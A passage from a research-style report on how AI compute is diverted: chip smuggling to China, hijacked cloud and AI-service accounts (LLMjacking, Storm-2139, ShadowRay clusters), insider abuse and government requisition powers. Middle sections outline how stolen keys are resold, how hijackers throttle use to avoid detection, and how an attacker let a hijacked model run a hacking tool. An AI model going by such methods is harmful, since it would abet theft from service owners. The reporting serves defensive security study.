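The facts are firmer in some smaller cases. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling, and investigators seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Epoch AI infers from the plea deal that 1,776 H100s probably reached China. In a Florida case, prosecutors say a sham property company exported 400 A100s between October 2024 and January 2025, and police stopped two later shipments. The proven cases involve a few thousand chips, while the estimate of 660,000 H100e depends almost entirely on allegations and on assumptions about undiscovered smuggling.

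Nvidia's claim in 2025 to have no evidence of diversion has become harder to reconcile with these cases. That October, it also denied that Megaspeed had ties to China (Shilov, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*). Yet Nvidia had put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list four months earlier, after the Commerce Department asked for its sales records (Business Standard, *Explained*). In 2026, prosecutors charged three people over a failed attempt to buy servers for China through Thailand. Nvidia told CRN that this showed its checks worked well and that the plotters "did not receive GPUs from us" (CRN, *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). That is plausible for this plot, but smugglers often buy from server makers and resellers, whose customers Nvidia may never check itself. The guilty pleas in Houston and in the Supermicro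 case show that some chips did get through.

### Who received the chips

Investigators know much more about the middlemen than about the end users. Epoch AI's market evidence comes from sellers, and few of them say who their customers are. Those who do mostly describe companies. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances.

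Chinese developers also had strong commercial reasons to buy American chips. According to CNAS, developers had trained only two of 22 notable Chinese models on Chinese chips. This shows that private demand alone could support a large black market, though developers did not necessarily train the other 20 on smuggled chips. They could also buy weaker Nvidia chips legally, rent compute abroad, or use chips bought before the controls.

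C4ADS found from contracts that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for about $1.7 million, usually as small items within much larger orders (*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an institute under the industry ministry, awarded a contract for four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University's container-terminal purchase had not got beyond a call for bids. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments through other Asian countries between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total.

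These quantities are small. The 56 chips would fill seven servers, and the 50 shipments together are worth about half a percent of the alleged Supermicro sales. C4ADS thinks its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the available documents. The documents are useful mainly because they identify buyers, including bodies under a Chinese ministry that American law bars from having the chips they bought.

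The Chinese military also wants such chips. Researchers at the Emerging Technology Observatory found hundreds of military requests for advanced American AI hardware from 2023 to 2026. In July 2024, a unit wanted to rent supercomputer time and required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. In May 2025, a military laboratory asked suppliers for 16 H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. These requests don't show that anyone delivered the hardware, and the researchers say they cannot judge how many American chips the military uses. Many of the documents they reviewed require domestic technology instead.

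The Lui case may be the largest example of a government purchase. In the Justice Department's announcement, an FBI official says that Lui "allegedly sold the Chinese government" hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology. The Los Angeles Times, citing the indictment, also names the government as the buyer, but The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* mentions only buyers in China. Neither newspaper names a ministry or military unit. If the FBI's statement is proved in court, this one private seller supplied a state with more chips than C4ADS found in all its records.

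### Did any government direct the smuggling?

A ministry or an army laboratory can obtain smuggled chips by publishing a request, choosing the cheapest bidder and leaving the supplier to find the goods. The military requests fit this pattern, because they are public and a unit with its own secret supply line would have little reason to advertise for 16 chips. However, researchers who rely on public documents would miss any secret purchases.

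The Megaspeed case comes closest to evidence of state direction. The company grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm with state investors, according to Shilov. Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, is alleged to be a Chinese spy. China calls the espionage claims unfounded, and Reuters could not verify them (dpa-AFX's *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026)). Singapore's prime minister said investigators questioned Huang and released her because there was no basis for further prosecution (The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*). But this doesn't clear her of spying, because Singapore's home ministry says it never investigated her alleged links to Chinese intelligence (Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026)). No one has publicly shown that she diverted chips or acted on orders.

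China's chip policy gives some reason to doubt that the government directs most of the smuggling. When the US again allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, Beijing restricted its import. It has also issued guidance to limit Chinese AI developers' use of foreign chips. A government that wanted as many American chips as possible would be unlikely to restrict legal imports. It might still want the best chips for a few favoured users while it pushes everyone else towards domestic suppliers. Smuggling would help it do that, because the US still withholds the fastest chips.

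The evidence that China tolerates the trade is better than the evidence that it runs it. Resale is legal there and sellers advertise openly, so a reseller in Shenzhen who supplies an army laboratory counts as a state-tolerated actor. The American, Taiwanese and Singaporean suppliers work in places China doesn't control, so they count as non-state actors unless someone shows that they took orders from the Chinese government. The known cases therefore suggest that private networks have moved most of the known chips. They can't show how well a government would do at smuggling chips, because none of them is clearly a state operation.

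### Why the trade has lasted

People have smuggled AI chips since at least 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that the number smuggled grew from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. The trade may have grown because the networks are resilient and replace the people they lose, or because hardly anyone tried to stop them. The growth in 2025 doesn't show which explanation is right, because Epoch AI's figures end in December 2025 and most of the important American arrests came later. Prosecutors charged the Supermicro group in March 2026 and Lui in October.

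An earlier episode offers some evidence that smuggling can survive arrests. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million, which the press linked to Nvidia chips. Other groups kept selling after the arrests. The Financial Times found more than $1 billion of sales in China between April and July, and the alleged Supermicro scheme made its $510 million of shipments that same spring. But the United States also banned the H20 that April, which left many Chinese buyers looking for another source, so demand may have risen by more than the arrests reduced supply.

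The evidence for weak enforcement is stronger. In a 2025 report, CNAS put the Bureau of Industry and Security's annual budget for enforcing export controls at about $55 million, and the likely profits from just three reported smuggling cases at $140 million. The budget had fallen in real terms even as the bureau took on new controls on chips and on exports to Russia. The bureau had so few people to check shipments that smugglers often needed little skill. Most of the Chinese sellers whom reporters interviewed used simple tricks, such as labelling shipments as tea or toys.

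The countries along the route did little either, mostly because their laws didn't require it. Singapore says it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it does prosecute fraud. Until July 2025, Malaysia required no permit to send American AI chips onwards. In the Lui case, prosecutors say a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 servers from one order had gone to China. If so, the sender probably didn't expect trouble from Malaysia.

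Officials moved slowly even after they became suspicious. The United States began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but added it to the Entity List only in November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that the listing will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips, because the Commerce Department left out a provision that extends such listings to chips made abroad, and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because another rule already covers the most advanced chips wherever they are made, and officials will now refuse Megaspeed a licence by default.

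Some smugglers failed when companies or police looked closely. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes how the three people in the Thailand plot allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million and then another 500. Neither deal went through, the first because of a company's compliance checks. One plotter allegedly boasted of having faked the paperwork weeks earlier. In the Florida case, police stopped two shipments containing ten supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200s. These examples come from prosecutors and include only attempts that somebody noticed, but they suggest that ordinary checks can stop ordinary smugglers, and that part of the trade has survived because few people made such checks.

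Enforcement has since become more serious. Gerut reports that Congress gave the bureau another $44 million, and that the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, which would double its staff. The bureau also announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the year to May 2026, but little of that concerns smuggled AI chips. About $347 million of it came from Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, and Cadence, which makes design software. Most investigations take years, and in one of the five American cases that EconoTimes reviewed, a judge has excluded key evidence.

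Smuggling networks will face a much harder test after 2026 than before. If smuggling falls sharply once a few large operators are in prison, the trade depended on them, and private networks are less durable than some analysts think. This is a real possibility because Supermicro and Megaspeed account for a large share of the known total. If the volume recovers under new names, as it may have done in 2025, the networks are as resilient as those analysts think. Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption may reduce the flow but gives no forecast.

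Known smuggling operations rarely lasted long. Prosecutors date Lui's shipments to 2023 and 2024 and the Supermicro purchases to 2024 and 2025, and the Florida group allegedly exported its 400 chips in four months. But American police cannot seize a server that is already running in China, and its owner can use it until it breaks down or is too slow to be worth the electricity. So a broker who stays in business for two years may supply compute that his customers can use for much longer.

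## Hijacked cloud accounts and servers

The owner of hijacked chips still houses and powers them, and can cut the hijacker off within minutes of noticing. Hijacked compute is therefore much easier to lose than a smuggled server. But hijacking takes almost no money to start and requires no freight company or false customs papers, so it suits criminals. How it compares with what states can do depends on how long owners take to notice and how much computing the hijacker does before then.

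### How stolen access becomes free computing

Companies that rent out computing identify customers by a password or a key, a long string of characters that a program sends instead of a password. Anyone who has the key can rent computing at the account owner's expense. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves steal others from badly maintained machines. Hijackers don't need a key when a company connects AI software to the internet without requiring a password.

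A hijacker can sell the stolen computing or use it himself, most often to mine cryptocurrency by doing calculations that a currency's network rewards with new coins. A reseller's customers pay him and send their requests to his server, which forwards them through whichever stolen accounts still work. If an owner closes one account, the customers may not notice, because their requests go through another.

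### Stolen access to AI models

The security company Sysdig gave the resale of stolen AI access its usual name, LLMjacking, in May 2024. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes attackers who took cloud credentials from a vulnerable machine and had a tool for testing credentials against ten AI services. Brucato calculated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. At the time, a customer of Amazon's cloud could process up to 500,000 tokens (pieces of words) per minute with Anthropic's Claude 2 model, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens. That comes to $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day, and reaching the limit in four regions at once would bring the daily bill to $46,080. This is a worst case, and Brucato doesn't report that any victim received such a bill.

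Actual use was much more uneven. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that attackers usually made a few hundred requests a day on the accounts Sysdig was monitoring. They made 61,000 in three hours on 11 July 2024 and another 15,000 on 24 July, together almost 90% of the 85,000 requests Sysdig detected. About 95% of the prompts it could read were role-playing conversations, many of them sexual. Others came from people who could not buy access legally, including a student in Russia who wanted help with a university project on chatbots. Sysdig found that sellers were also serving users whom AI companies had banned.

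*Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a case from a report by the security company CrowdStrike. In May 2026, an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, about 300 times the rate of Sysdig's busiest three hours. The requests varied in length and went to several models, so CrowdStrike thinks many came from the intruder's paying customers. The cloud service's automatic limits then slowed the requests. CrowdStrike (2026) reports "large-scale financial and operational impact" but gives no final bill. It also found that criminal activity aimed at cloud systems rose by 171% between July 2025 and June 2026, although a security company's count depends partly on how many customers it has and how closely it looks.

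Reselling hijacked AI access has become something like an ordinary trade. For *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) set up decoy AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in about five weeks. They describe a network of machines that searches the internet for unprotected servers, a second operation that tests those servers, and a marketplace that sells access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. The marketplace advertised on chat services, accepted PayPal and was still open when they published. The 35,000 sessions are a poor measure of how much computing it sold, because an attack on a decoy yields the attacker very little and, by late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate group looking for ways into company networks. Cohen and Fogel work for a company that sells protection against such attacks.

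Even the worst case diverts only a modest amount of compute. At roughly $3 per hour to rent an H100, Brucato's $46,080 would pay for 640 H100s for a day. The thief would probably get the use of far fewer, because the price of a model's answers also covers development costs and the provider's profit. He also doesn't control the chips, so he can't train his own model on them. He can only query someone else's model and perhaps use the answers for distillation.

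Small amounts of stolen AI access can still be dangerous. In a later case, Sysdig caught an attacker who had connected an automated hacking tool to a model on someone else's server, so that the model made the decisions at each stage of a break-in. This takes very little compute compared with training, and the attacker needs access to the server only while the tool is running.

### The action against Storm-2139

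Microsoft made the best-documented attempt to close down a reseller. According to the security news site teiss, the company discovered in July 2024 that a group was abusing its Azure OpenAI Service, through which business customers use OpenAI's models. In December it sued ten unidentified people, and a court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and names four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft says some members wrote the tools and others supplied them to paying users, who made sexual images of celebrities and other forbidden content. The group had collected credentials that customers had left exposed in public sources.

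Soon after the seizure, members began to guess at each other's real names in public chats, and several suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One person who emailed the lawyers claimed that a single server in the trade had more than 3,500 users, but nobody has confirmed this. Microsoft's later summary, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, claims that the action "severed the group's revenue streams".

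The claim of success is Microsoft's own, and there is some reason to doubt it. The case was a civil lawsuit, and in February 2025 the company was still preparing to refer suspects to the police. The marketplace that Cohen and Fogel found was operating openly a year later. Nothing suggests that the same people ran it, but new sellers seem to appear much as they do in the chip trade. Storm-2139 survived for about five months after Microsoft discovered the abuse, even though Microsoft was revoking stolen access during that time, so a reseller can stay in business after many of the accounts it sells have been shut off.

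### Hijacked clusters

Some hijackers control the machines themselves. Ray is free software that divides AI jobs among many computers. Its developers designed it for closed networks, where everyone with access is trusted. But some users leave it open to the internet, which lets intruders run commands on a whole cluster, sometimes including its Nvidia chips. Researchers at Oligo Security named these attacks ShadowRay. The Hacker News (2025) dates the first wave to between September 2023 and March 2024. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report finding another in early November 2025. It was still going on when they published on 18 November, and the attackers were using captured clusters to capture more.

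Wiz, a cloud security company, reports that the code-hosting site GitLab banned the attackers' accounts in early November and that they soon rebuilt their operation on its competitor GitHub. They also limited their programs to about 60% of a machine's processing power so that owners wouldn't notice the slowdown. Besides mining, they copied company data, source code and AI models.

These hijacked clusters are more valuable for AI than stolen access to a chatbot because their chips may have the fast links that training needs, but the hijackers mostly used them to mine cryptocurrency. Mining uses small, independent calculations, so a miner who loses half the machines still earns half as much from the rest. Someone training a large model would need the same machines for weeks and would have to bring in large amounts of data without the owner noticing. Hijackers can also sell cryptocurrency immediately,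 but would find few buyers for a half-trained model.

ShadowRay has lasted more than two years if its waves are counted together. That length mostly reflects the supply of unprotected clusters, rather than the length of any single hijack. Ray's developers regard the open access as a design choice, so no update has removed it, and each new owner who leaves a cluster unprotected adds to the supply. An attacker who holds a changing collection of clusters, each for a few weeks, could run finished models for a long time but would struggle to train one.

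### Fraud and insiders

Between January and August 2021, Charles Parks, an American who called himself a cryptocurrency influencer, used more than $3.5 million worth of cloud computing without paying for it and mined nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. He opened many accounts with two large providers under different names and companies, according to the US Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025). He told one provider that he was building an online training company for 10,000 students. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, had to give up $500,000 and a Mercedes, and was sentenced in August 2025 to a year and a day in prison.

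At $3 per hour, $3.5 million would rent about 200 H100s for eight months. If each ran at 4×10^14 FLOP per second, together they would perform about 1.7×10^24 FLOP, less than 5% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Parks got less compute than that, because H100s didn't exist in 2021 and one of the currencies he mined, Monero, is mined mostly on ordinary processors. So one of the largest proven thefts of cloud computing would have supplied only a small fraction of the compute needed to train a large model from 2024.

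The case also helps explain why criminals have moved from mining to reselling AI access. Parks earned less than 30 cents from mining for each dollar of computing he stole. A reseller who charges 40% to 60% below the normal price takes in 40 to 60 cents for each dollar of AI use, if he can find enough customers. Either business would lose money if the criminal had to pay for the computing.

Insiders start with an advantage because they already have access. In February 2018, Russian security officers detained engineers at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov for trying to mine cryptocurrency on its computers. Press reports said that the engineers had connected a supercomputer to the internet, although the laboratory kept it offline for secrecy, and that the connection alerted the security department. The laboratory confirmed an unauthorised attempt at mining, and Russian courts later convicted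 several engineers. They tried to use a state's computers for themselves, so this counts as non-state diversion. The case suggests that computing is hard to hijack at a tightly guarded facility, at least for anyone who has to send the results outside.

### How long intruders stay

Security companies measure persistence by dwell time, the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days in the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage cases was 122 days. Dwell time reached nearly 400 days in a suspected Chinese campaign, according to Google's researchers, that used malicious software called BRICKSTORM. By then many victims could not find out how the intruders had got in, because companies commonly delete their activity records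 after 90 days.

In February 2024, American agencies and their foreign partners warned that Volt Typhoon, a group that they say works for the Chinese state, had kept access to some victims' networks for even longer, at least five years. They believe the group wanted to be able to disrupt American infrastructure, such as power and water, in a future conflict.

The 14-day median covers all intrusions, including espionage, so the roughly ninefold gap between it and the figure for spies is not a direct comparison of spies with criminals. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) attributes the median's rise largely to spies and North Korean IT workers, so the median for criminals alone is probably shorter. But much of the crime in Mandiant's records is extortion, in which the attacker ends his own secrecy by demanding a ransom. A miner or reseller has no reason to reveal himself and would like to stay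 as long as a spy. Companies are also less likely to hire expensive investigators for a mining program than for a ransom demand, so the 14-day median may be a poor guide to how long attackers keep hijacked computing.

### Does a long stay mean long use of compute?

A spy who breaks into a server can stay hidden because he needs to use very little of it. He may send a few messages a month, or none until his government wants something. Someone who hijacks chips for their computing power cannot hide as easily. A busy H100 draws much more power than an idle one, so running a hundred chips that should be idle adds tens of kilowatts to the owner's power use. If the chips should be busy, the owner's jobs slow down. In a rented cloud, the extra work appears on the bill.

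Intruders can hide some of this by using only part of the hardware. The table shows how long a hijacker using all of a cluster's chips would take to get as much computing as from a longer stay at a lower level of use.

| Length of stay | Using 1% of capacity | Using 60% of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (median for all intrusions) | 3 hours | 8 days |
| 122 days (median for espionage) | 1.2 days | 73 days |
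| 400 days (about the BRICKSTORM figure) | 4 days | 240 days |
| 5 years (Volt Typhoon's longest known stays) | 18 days | 3 years |

A spy who took 1% of a cluster for five years would get about as much computing as a criminal who took all of it for two and a half weeks. Staying longer helps only if the intruder can also use a large share of the chips, and the longer he does that, the more bills and maintenance checks he has to get past undetected.

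Most of the long state intrusions were also in systems unlikely to have many AI chips. According to Kutscher, BRICKSTORM runs on network equipment, which has little storage and can't run normal security software. This made the intruders hard to find, but such equipment doesn't contain AI chips. Volt Typhoon's targets, utilities and other infrastructure companies, aren't known for large AI clusters either. The public record shows that state hackers can keep access to a network for years, but not that they have used anyone's AI chips for that long.

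Heavy use can still go unnoticed for some time. Parks's providers asked him about suspicious activity and unpaid bills, and he put them off with stories until August 2021. Shivam points out that each request from a stolen account can look legitimate, and that some companies leave AI spending to their accountants instead of their security staff. The ShadowRay miners, who presumably had some experience of what owners notice, thought 60% usage was low enough to escape attention.

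A patient state would have its best chance inside an organization with a very large cluster. One per cent of a cluster of 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips, enough to do a third of Llama 3.1 405B's training computation in a year. Renting that many would cost about $26 million a year at $3 per chip per hour. The owner would probably notice the loss, because AI companies rarely have enough chips and plan their use closely. The intruder would also have to get jobs past the software that assigns work to each machine. There seems to be no public case of this kind, though a successful operation might well remain secret.

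A government also has reasons not to hijack computers for AI. Secret access to a foreign company or power grid is worth more to an intelligence agency than the computing it could take there, and heavy use would put that access at risk. If a state can buy or rent chips through intermediaries, it gets machines that won't be shut down by a victim who notices the bill. Hijacking makes most sense for a state that needs a small amount of AI compute for a short time and doesn't want the work traced to its own computers, for example during a cyberattack.

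### North Korea, a state that steals for money

North Korean hackers also steal money for their government. In February 2025 they took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, according to the FBI. The US government says such thefts help pay for the country's weapons. North Korea also sends out IT workers who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and pass on their wages. Mandiant found that these workers made up most of the malicious insiders in its 2025 cases, and that their median dwell time was 122 days, the same as for spies. They can stay that long partly because they do the work they were hired for and have accounts issued by their employers.

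North Korean hackers have also hijacked computers for mining, though the known amounts are small. South Korea's government-backed Financial Security Institute found that a North Korean group called Andariel had taken over a South Korean company's server in 2017 and mined about 70 Monero coins, then worth some $25,000. The Bybit theft brought in 60,000 times as much. A government that can steal from exchanges has little reason to mine on other people's machines. The remote workers would be well placed to use an employer's AI chips, but no well-documented case shows them doing so on a large scale.

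North Korea protects its hackers from arrest, whereas Parks went to prison and Microsoft's lawsuit set the members of Storm-2139 against each other. American prosecutors first charged a North Korean government hacker in 2018, but they cannot arrest hackers whom the North Korean government shelters, and the thefts have continued. The state has kept stealing for longer than most criminals could, although these thefts were of money rather than compute.

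Stolen money could in principle buy compute. Greg Lui's firm allegedly paid about $280,000 for servers with eight H100s, and at that price $1.5 billion would buy more than 40,000 H100s. North Korea could not get that many, because it would lose part of the money in laundering and smugglers charge a premium. It would also need sellers willing to risk supplying it and enough reliable electricity to run the machines.

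## What governments can command: money, chips, power and law

A government with AI data centres on its territory can get compute without smuggling chips or stealing passwords. It can rent chips, order a company to provide them or build its own data centre, and then make it a crime to reveal what the chips are doing. A company can do some of this too, but it can't imprison an employee who talks or turn away police with a search warrant.

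Redirecting compute in this way usually breaks no domestic law, so it counts as diversion only if a treaty or another country's rules forbid it. For example, if the Chinese army took over H200 chips that the US government had approved for a commercial buyer, it would break American export rules but probably no Chinese ones.

### American powers over compute

The strongest American power comes from the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The U.S. Code section *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the President make a company accept defence orders if he finds it "capable of their performance", and put them ahead of all others. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires.

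The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that agencies regularly use the priority power, including for software. An agency could use it to order time on thousands of AI chips from a cloud company, which would have to make its other customers wait. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, tells businesses in its guidance to accept such an order if they normally sell the item and can meet the delivery terms. Cloud companies rent out AI chips every day, so they would find it hard to refuse.

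The allocation power goes further, but presidents have barely used it since the Korean War, when the government rationed aluminium and copper. The President may control the "general distribution of any material in the civilian market" only if he finds that the material is scarce and essential, and that the military can't otherwise get enough without badly disrupting the market. No court seems to have decided whether rented computing is a "material", or whether taking a tenth of one cloud company's chips would count as controlling general distribution. The priority power excludes "contracts of employment", so the government could claim a company's machines but couldn't use this power to make its engineers stay and run them.

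Congress also has to keep renewing the Defense Production Act. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. It also lists two lapses, one that lasted from October 1990 to August 1991 and spanned the whole Gulf War, and another in October and November 2025. The Act was next due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension in its draft of a stopgap spending law, and Congress evidently passed one, since the administration was invoking the Act in late October to raise fuel production (CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). The extension may be short, because the spending law funds the government only until 11 December (GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production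 Starts*).

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would allow control of civilian distribution for only one year, plus up to 180 days if the President reports to Congress that he needs the extra time. If Congress passed it, a President would need another legal basis to hold a large part of the country's AI chips for several years.

The Act doesn't make anything secret, so agencies mostly rely on classified contracts for secrecy. Under these contracts, the company needs a security clearance and its staff can go to prison for disclosing what they know. A 2009 executive order normally requires agencies to declassify historical records after 25 years, by which time today's chips will be worthless.

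A government agency that wants to hide only the purpose of its compute doesn't need a hidden site. It can run a classified project in a publicly known building, because outsiders can't see what it runs there. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI computing for American agencies, including capacity for secret and top-secret work. It planned to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts, enough to power about a million H100s.

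Secrecy orders are much narrower. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application if disclosure might harm national security. It can renew the order every year, and several thousand are in force. Such an order could keep a chip design or a training method secret if someone had applied to patent it, but it couldn't conceal a data centre.

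### The defence department's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US defence department tried to force Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to drop restrictions on how the department could use them. The dispute was about the use of a model, so it is only indirect evidence about chips. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract barred the department from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to give up the two restrictions.

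On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to back down on its AI safeguards. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that he threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to make it tailor its model to the military's needs. Rozenshtein points out that these threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable. Some experts told AP that using the Act this way would be unprecedented (*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

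Whether the Act would have worked depends on what the government demanded. If it wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that it was buying an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government here. Ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks would have been closer to demanding a new product, which the Act doesn't clearly cover. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech.

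By Friday the administration had apparently dropped this threat, according to Lawfare, so the courts never had to rule on it. The administration chose the supply-chain designation and a government-wide ban instead. Hegseth issued the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in a different court for each.

In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked the government-wide ban. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The rulings differ partly because the two laws are worded differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the San Francisco case concerns sabotage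 by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington judges therefore didn't require proof of bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that they resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had apparently not answered by early December. For now, the department can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts,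 while Judge Lin's order still blocks the wider ban.

The government has hurt Anthropic, which claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but has not obtained what it demanded. Anthropic has kept its restrictions, and no court has ordered it to supply or retrain anything. But one company's refusal does little to constrain a government that can buy something similar from a competitor, and other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the department's terms, at least for unclassified work.

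American officials would probably find it easier to requisition compute than to requisition a model without its safeguards. A company that already rents out AI chips can't easily argue that the government is asking for a new product, because the chips work the same way for every customer. The Washington ruling may also help officials. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of whether the government could now blacklist a cloud company for saying it would cut off a service if the government didn't pay.

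### Chinese law

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader on paper. Article 7 obliges all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for this help. Neither article mentions computing. Article 17 comes closer, because it lets intelligence officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, though they must pay compensation. A data centre is a building, but it is unclear whether the article covers the servers inside. There seems to be no public case of an agency using any of these articles to take AI chips.

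Western governments cited the law when they excluded the Chinese company Huawei from their telephone networks. Huawei replied that the law didn't oblige it to spy on customers, and Article 7 does require cooperation only "in accordance with law". However, a Chinese company that wanted to refuse on this ground would need a court willing to rule against an intelligence agency. The Communist Party controls the courts, so a lawsuit like Anthropic's is hard to imagine in China.

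The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 covers property more directly. Once the state has ordered mobilisation, officials may requisition "civil resources", including equipment and facilities, and the owners have to accept. But mobilisation requires a formal decision by the state's top leaders, and foreign governments would probably notice it. State ownership is likely to be more useful for a long and quiet diversion. China's state-owned telephone companies run large cloud businesses, and officials can instruct them without invoking either law.

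According to Epoch AI, China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, so 100,000 would have been about 5% of that. The government could take that many without shutting down the country's AI industry. It could not take chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or other countries.

### What 100,000 H100e cost

The following estimate assumes that the buyer can get H100s for about $280,000 per eight-chip server, the price Greg Lui's firm allegedly paid. The other prices are rough industry figures.

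- Servers: 12,500 × $280,000 = $3.5 billion
- Network, storage and spare parts: about $0.5 billion
- Buildings, with cooling and power equipment: 130 megawatts × $11 million = $1.4 billion
- Electricity for one year: 130 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $80 per megawatt-hour = $0.09 billion

This comes to about $5.5 billion for construction and the first year's electricity, excluding staff. The server price looks realistic. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the hardware of xAI's Colossus, which then had 200,000 chips, at $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. Newer chips would probably reduce the cost per H100e.

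| Source of money | Amount | Time needed to raise $5.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence budget, 2024 | $106 billion | 19 days |
| British intelligence agencies, one recent year | about $5 billion | about a year |
| Ransomware payments worldwide, 2024 | $0.8 billion | nearly 7 years |

The American figure combines the government's published civilian and military intelligence budgets. The ransomware figure, $814 million, comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. It covers all known gangs, which can't pool their money. The American agencies couldn't spend their whole budget on chips either, but the construction cost, spread over five years, plus electricity would come to less than $1.2 billion a year, or about 1% of the budget. The same project would be a very large commitment for Britain, and most countries' intelligence agencies could not afford it.

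The comparison understates what smugglers can buy, however, because they pay for chips with their customers' money, not their own profits. The company at the centre of the Supermicro case allegedly bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in two years, nearly half the cost of the example. Private networks can therefore handle very large sums if the end customer has a commercial use for the compute. A state's financial advantage is greatest when a project earns nothing or takes years to produce anything useful.

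### Companies with more compute than governments

Large technology companies don't fit the comparison, because they own more AI compute than most governments. Pilz and his colleagues found that companies' share of known AI supercomputing power grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Their data cover only 10% to 20% of the world total and would leave out secret government machines, but these gaps can't easily explain such a large difference.

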